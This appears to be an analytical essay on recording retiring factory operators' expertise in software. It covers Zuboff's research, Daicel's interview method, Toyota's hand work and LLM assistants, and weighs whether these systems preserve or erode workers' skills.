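Zuboff visited workplaces that had recently computerised and described them in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). The workplaces included three paper mills, a bank and a pharmaceutical company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*.

Before the computers came, mill operators relied heavily on their senses. They could judge pulp by handling it and tell from a boiler's sound whether it was running well. Zuboff called these largely tacit abilities "action-centred skills". The new control rooms cut operators off from the sounds, smells and textures that these skills depended on. Some operators felt they had lost touch with the process, though they were still responsible for it.

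The operators now needed what Zuboff called intellective skill. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones's reconstruction of her argument, lists its parts as abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. Suppose a screen shows the level in a tank falling, although nobody has changed the flow into it. The operator can't see the tank, so they have to think of possible causes, such as a leak or a faulty gauge, and work out which other reading to check to tell these apart. Someone who learns to do this may understand the mill better than before, because the screens show how one part affects another.

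Whether operators learned from the computer's data depended a good deal on their managers. Zuboff distinguished automating, in which the computer takes over work, from "informating", in which it also produces data that people can learn from. At a mill she called Tiger Creek, production workers at first saw the same cost and price figures as managers, and used them to make profitable changes. But workers who can do this take over part of the managers' job, which some managers find threatening. Zuboff, quoted by Burton-Jones, described a cycle that can follow, in which managers limit workers' discretion and workers withdraw because they feel they have none.

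Zuboff watched and interviewed people, so her evidence is much stronger on how the change felt than on how well operators could run a mill without the computer. Later researchers have done little to test her ideas. Although her book is one of the most celebrated in its field, Burton-Jones found that researchers had used her theory in a "limited and piecemeal fashion".

### How Daicel questioned its operators

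Daicel began planning its system in the mid-1990s, as a generation of operators approached retirement. Becoming fully competent in a chemical plant's control room takes more than ten years, according to an engineering professor in JMA Management Review's *ダイセル式生産革新* (2010). The magazine's publisher, the Japan Management Association, promotes the method with Daicel. The other main account, *SDGs を支える生産革新の取り組み* (Miyoshi 三好, 2022), is by a Daicel employee. Both accounts are therefore detailed about the method but uncritical of its results.

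The interviews were the third of four stages. First, middle managers from across a plant met away from work once a month for more than half a year to map who did what and where effort was wasted. They then agreed on common names for equipment, standardised the drawings and got rid of minor faults that kept operators busy. The company recorded how operators made decisions only after this work was done, and the software came last.

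Miyoshi gives a good reason for this order. If a plant is still unstable during the interviews, operators mostly explain how they dealt with past trouble, and the record leaves out what they do to prevent it. A veteran who adjusts a valve before a temperature starts to drift has no incident to report. Many interviews with experts probably have this weakness, since people remember fixing a problem better than they remember an uneventful shift.

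Daicel's interview method adapts HAZOP, a standard safety review in which a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure were too high or too low. Daicel's version asks what a skilled operator would do about it. For each situation, the interviewers record what the operator watches, how they judge it and what they then do, with separate answers for safety, stability, quality and cost. A made-up entry might look like this:

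| Step | What the interviewers record |
|---|---|
| Watch | The temperature at the top of a distillation column has risen by 2°C |
| Judge the cause | If the cooling water is also warmer, suspect the weather; if not, check the feed |
| Judge the effect | Quality will suffer first; there is no danger yet |
| Act | Reduce the steam slightly, wait ten minutes and look again |

Engineers then check the answers against physical and chemical principles, using checklists for common equipment such as pumps and heat exchangers. Miyoshi says the finished system holds "know-why" as well as know-how. This would be an important improvement on Campbell's rule for its cooker valve, which gave a diagnosis without the reasoning.

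### What ten million decisions amount to

Yoshimi Ogawa, the engineer behind the method, told JMA Management Review in 2010 that the plant's system held nearly 10 million decision flows for normal operation. Miyoshi's paper gives "several million" case studies for the whole plant. The two figures may count different things, but neither source explains how its figure was reached.

Operators can't have dictated all 10 million decisions one by one. At one a minute, recording them would take a single interviewer about 83 working years. The total more likely comes from combining conditions. For example, a plant with 10,000 instrument readings, each of which can be too high or too low, has 20,000 possible deviations. Combining these with four aims, 25 possible causes and five responses gives 10 million combinations. Such a record could thoroughly cover everything the instruments measure and still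 omit a smell or vibration they don't detect.

Daicel compares operators' daily actions with the record to find decisions it doesn't yet contain. Operators take several thousand actions a day, but Ogawa said the checks had found only about 100 new decisions in ten years of running the system. The record may have been nearly complete, or operators may seldom depart from the software's guidance, in which case the checks would find little new even if the guidance could be better. Ogawa said that people make more decisions than the system holds, and that a company should treat even years of captured know-how as incomplete.

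### Fewer people for the same plant

Daicel reports the effect on staffing as ratios, not headcounts. Labour productivity tripled, against a target of doubling, production costs fell by 20%, and each operator could monitor two to three times as much of the plant. If output had stayed the same, 100 people could have done the work that used to take 300. The recorded decisions don't account for all of these gains, because Daicel also reorganised jobs, merged control rooms and removed many of the small faults that had taken up operators' time.

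Having each operator monitor more of the plant makes it depend on the software even if nobody loses any skill. An operator who could run one section unaided can't necessarily run three at once. If the software's guidance failed, Daicel might need more operators than it still employs, and retraining the current ones would not solve that shortage.

In 2021 the company began installing a new version at Aboshi that combines the recorded decisions with AI to detect abnormal changes early and work out the best operating conditions. Miyoshi says operators now prevent problems instead of clearing up after them. The software also does some of the monitoring and judging that the original interviews were meant to help people do. Miyoshi gives no figures for missed faults or false alarms.

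Daicel, a partner of Hitachi, also records physical work. Hitachi Vantara's *Manufacturing Solution* describes cameras that track the position of workers' hands, elbows and shoulders and compare their movements with a standard model.

Daicel also runs centres where operators and engineers practise in mock-up plants, according to its *Support for Human Resource Development*. Its *Process Safety and Disaster Prevention* describes maintenance training in which instructors stage a fault and trainees have to find the cause themselves. Exercises like these could help prevent never-skilling, because the trainees practise diagnosis. Daicel does not appear to have published results showing whether its younger operators diagnose faults as well as the veterans did.

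### A second plant, and an explosion

Mitsui Chemicals adopted the method at its Iwakuni-Ohtake works, where 60% of employees were in their fifties. One certified interviewer questioned each veteran while another wrote. The veterans were more cooperative than managers had expected, perhaps because their methods were about to become the plant's standard. The interviews also exposed errors in piping drawings that staff had already revised once.

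The new system started in one part of the works in October 2008. Yoshiki Yamaguchi, the plant's manager, compared it to satellite navigation for a lost driver. Younger operators liked it, but some veterans relied on their own judgment instead. Yamaguchi felt that operators were making fewer mistakes but had no figures to support this. His comparison also suggests a risk that operators who have always followed the system may never learn to run the plant without it.

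In April 2012 an explosion at the same works killed an operator. *重大事故の比較*, a comparison of accidents by the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan, reports that after an emergency shutdown, staff released an automatic safety device without approval, stirring in the reactor stopped for 94 minutes, and the reaction ran out of control. Nobody has established a link between the explosion and the recorded knowledge or any dependence on it.

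Two other Japanese chemical plants had fatal explosions within the same ten months, and press reports blamed ageing equipment and declining technical ability. 高圧ガス保安協会's *最近の重大事故に共通する要因* (2013) objected that ageing could not have been the cause, and that the talk of declining ability did not specify whose ability had declined or when. The same objection applies to anyone who cites a factory accident as proof of deskilling without evidence of the operators' earlier skills.

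Japan's industry ministry (METI) warned in *スマート化の基本的な考え方とＩｏＴ・ビッグデータ等の活用* (2015) that serious accidents might become more likely as experienced maintenance and safety staff retired and plants aged. Over a third of refinery workers were 51 or older in 2014. The ministry proposed using sensors and data to complement people.

### Toyota's return to hand work

Toyota has tried to keep training experts instead of storing their expertise. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the carmaker had set up about 100 workplaces in Japan where people did by hand what machines would normally do. At one plant, workers turned and hammered hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran in charge of the effort, argued that workers have to understand a process before they can teach a machine to do it better.

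Toyota said that lessons from the hand work had helped it reduce the material wasted in making crankshafts by about 10%. This is the company's own figure, and other changes may have contributed. But the reasoning is sound, because a worker who has shaped a part by hand may also know when a defect began to form, while one who has only loaded a forging machine sees just that the part is bad.

Toyota's hand production resembles Bainbridge's advice that operators should regularly take manual control, but Toyota wanted better machines as well as practised workers. A factory could record its veterans' decisions and also make newcomers do some of the work by hand. The Toyota approach is harder to copy in a chemical plant because, as Miyoshi points out, the material changes inside pipes and tanks where nobody can see it, so operators always work from indirect measurements. A mock-up plant is probably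 the nearest equivalent.

### What companies say their software does now

GE Appliances has gathered data from cameras and sensors for more than a decade. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes its plant in LaFayette, Georgia, where cameras check for mistakes such as the wrong gasket on an oven. When a camera detects one, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud rock music until somebody comes. Managers start the day with AI-written reports on problems and how to fix them. The company says it runs 800 AI agents across its operations, according to PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*.

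Bill Good, the company's head of manufacturing, has worked in the field for nearly 40 years. He told NPR that AI had narrowed the gap between veterans like him and people with about five years in the job, and said of the software, "It can outthink me." Good has the experience to judge, but this is an executive's impression of his own company's system. The gap might have narrowed because newer staff have learned more, which would still help them if the system stopped, or because they now rely on the system to look up what they would otherwise have to know.

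The expertise at GE Appliances also seems to come mostly from the machines' data rather than from interviews with people about to retire. In Zuboff's terms, the data could informate the workforce or mainly strengthen management. Good says he used to call his plant managers to ask how they were running, and now he asks, "Why are you running so poorly?"

Hadrian, an American company founded in 2020, has built its business on the shortage of experienced machinists. It makes metal parts for space and defence companies, using software that does much of the planning and setup machinists used to do. The company says that people with no machining experience can become productive in its factories within weeks. That is plausible for the tasks the software leaves them, but Hadrian does not appear to have published any test of whether they could work in an ordinary machine shop or notice when the software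 had chosen the wrong tool.

In some plants, the software leaves operators very little to do. *Improvement of Grade-Change Operation / Japan Polychem Corporation, Kawasaki Factory*, published by the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a Japanese plastics plant that often switches between grades of product. Skilled operators and engineers spent about seven person-months putting their routines for more than 100 kinds of switch into the plant's software. Each switch had taken an operator 100 to 200 control actions, but now took only two, start and stop. Yokogawa says this also cut off-grade product by 20% on average. An operator who joined later would get almost no practice at switching grades, although the software allows people to step in by hand.

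Mitsui Chemicals has done something similar with an office task, deciding which tank should hold which liquid and when to test and ship it. The company says software built on experienced planners' knowledge cut the hours this takes by 80% (Indian Chemical News, *Mitsui Chemicals automates tank allocation planning*). The risk is closer to AccComp's, because a planner who never works out an allocation may not know which constraints the program leaves out.

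### Asking a chatbot or a colleague

Language models have made it easier to give operators a record they can query. Over two years, Kernan Freire, He and colleagues tested voice assistants on smartphones, and then chatbots based on language models, with workers in factories. Workers thought the assistants could help them solve production problems faster. They also worried that managers would use the tools to monitor them, found it a burden to add their own knowledge, and thought some of it was hard to share this way.

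In a separate 2024 study, *Knowledge Sharing in Manufacturing Using LLM-Powered Tools*, Kernan Freire and other colleagues built a system that answered questions using a factory's documents and expert operators' problem reports. People who tried it expected to find information faster, but still preferred to learn from a human expert when one was available. The researchers also compared several language models on such questions and found that GPT-4 did best, though freely available models did nearly as well.

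These studies are useful for learning what people think of the tools, but their user tests were small and measured little else. A benchmark score can't replace measuring errors on the shop floor. Even the best system in the *KUPAS MASTER* evaluation fell short of full marks, and an operator would still have to tell its poor answers from its good ones. Researchers do not yet seem to have measured how often operators act on a wrong answer, or how well they solve the same problems after a year with the assistant and without it.

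The preference for a human expert has a practical basis. A colleague can come and look at the machine, ask what the operator has already tried, and notice when the operator is asking the wrong question. But a retired colleague can't do this, and without a chatbot, many plants would realistically have no one to answer questions on the night shift.

### Does capture save expertise or use it up?

Kriti Sharma argues in *AI will infiltrate the industrial workforce in 2026* (2026) that industry is close to losing abilities such as diagnosing a failing motor by its sound. By her own estimate, it has one or two years left to record decades of knowledge. She is chief executive of IFS Nexus Black, which sells AI products to manufacturers and energy companies, so she has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as urgent. She also expects AI to make skills training ten times faster, but cites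 no trial that found this.

The underlying argument, that a partial record is better than none once the expert has gone, does not depend on her figures. The gains of new customer-support agents are good evidence that software built on skilled colleagues' work can help beginners perform well sooner. Sharma agrees that workers must understand the systems they run and that AI can't do the job alone.

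Michael Holmes, who has spent almost 30 years in textile and furniture manufacturing, objects that a searchable manual can't hold everything an experienced worker knows. In *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026), he warns employers not to mistake access to information for competence. He owns HMA Consulting Group and HMA Tech, so he may have a commercial interest in how factories adopt AI. He proposes that senior staff get paid time to explain exceptions and past decisions, and that newcomers get supervised practice alongside the software.

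Ford has taken on about 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees, to mentor younger staff, review designs and reprogram AI tools that were not working well, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The total also includes people Ford promoted, according to GoAuto. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had wrongly expected AI and a set of design requirements to produce good quality by themselves. He added that Ford had not preserved what experienced engineers knew before many left, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*.

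Better records of its engineers' knowledge might have spared Ford some of this trouble. But when Ford needed that knowledge, it hired design engineers, whose work includes judging new designs that no old record covers. Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. It credits both the engineers and AI, but it made other changes at the same time, so the ranking can't show how much either contributed. Design engineers also do different work from plant operators.

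The dispute about junior posts is about where the next veterans will come from. JPT's *The SME Paradox*, a commentary in a petroleum engineers' magazine, argues that routine tasks such as running reservoir simulations teach young engineers to spot bad data and question neat results. If AI does these tasks, juniors become productive sooner but don't gain judgement any faster. The commentary compares a career to a curve fitted to experimental data, because engineers can judge reliably within the range of situations they have handled but are guessing outside it. It recommends sending people who work mainly at screens into the field, especially for start-ups and troubleshooting.

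This argument is much like the Brookings one about office work and has the same gap in its evidence. JPT acknowledges that its figures on falling employment among young workers are not specific to petroleum engineering. Many factory employers complain of the opposite problem, a shortage of workers. Ford's chief executive has put the American shortage at 600,000 factory workers, and GE Appliances recently added 600 jobs in Georgia. A plant that can't fill its junior posts has more reason to use software that makes newcomers useful quickly, and the software doesn't displace trainees the plant couldn't hire.

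No plant appears to have published measurements of how well its operators performed unaided before and after it installed a system that records veterans' knowledge, so claims that these systems preserve or erode skill rest on indirect evidence. Daicel could come close to testing both claims in its existing mock-up plants. It could give operators who trained before and after the system the same staged faults, including some that the recorded decisions don't cover, and see who finds the cause without guidance.

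If one operator now monitors what three used to, the control room has about a third as many posts in which anyone can spend the ten years it takes to become an expert. Even if those operators are excellent, the company has fewer of them to interview when the process changes and the record needs updating.
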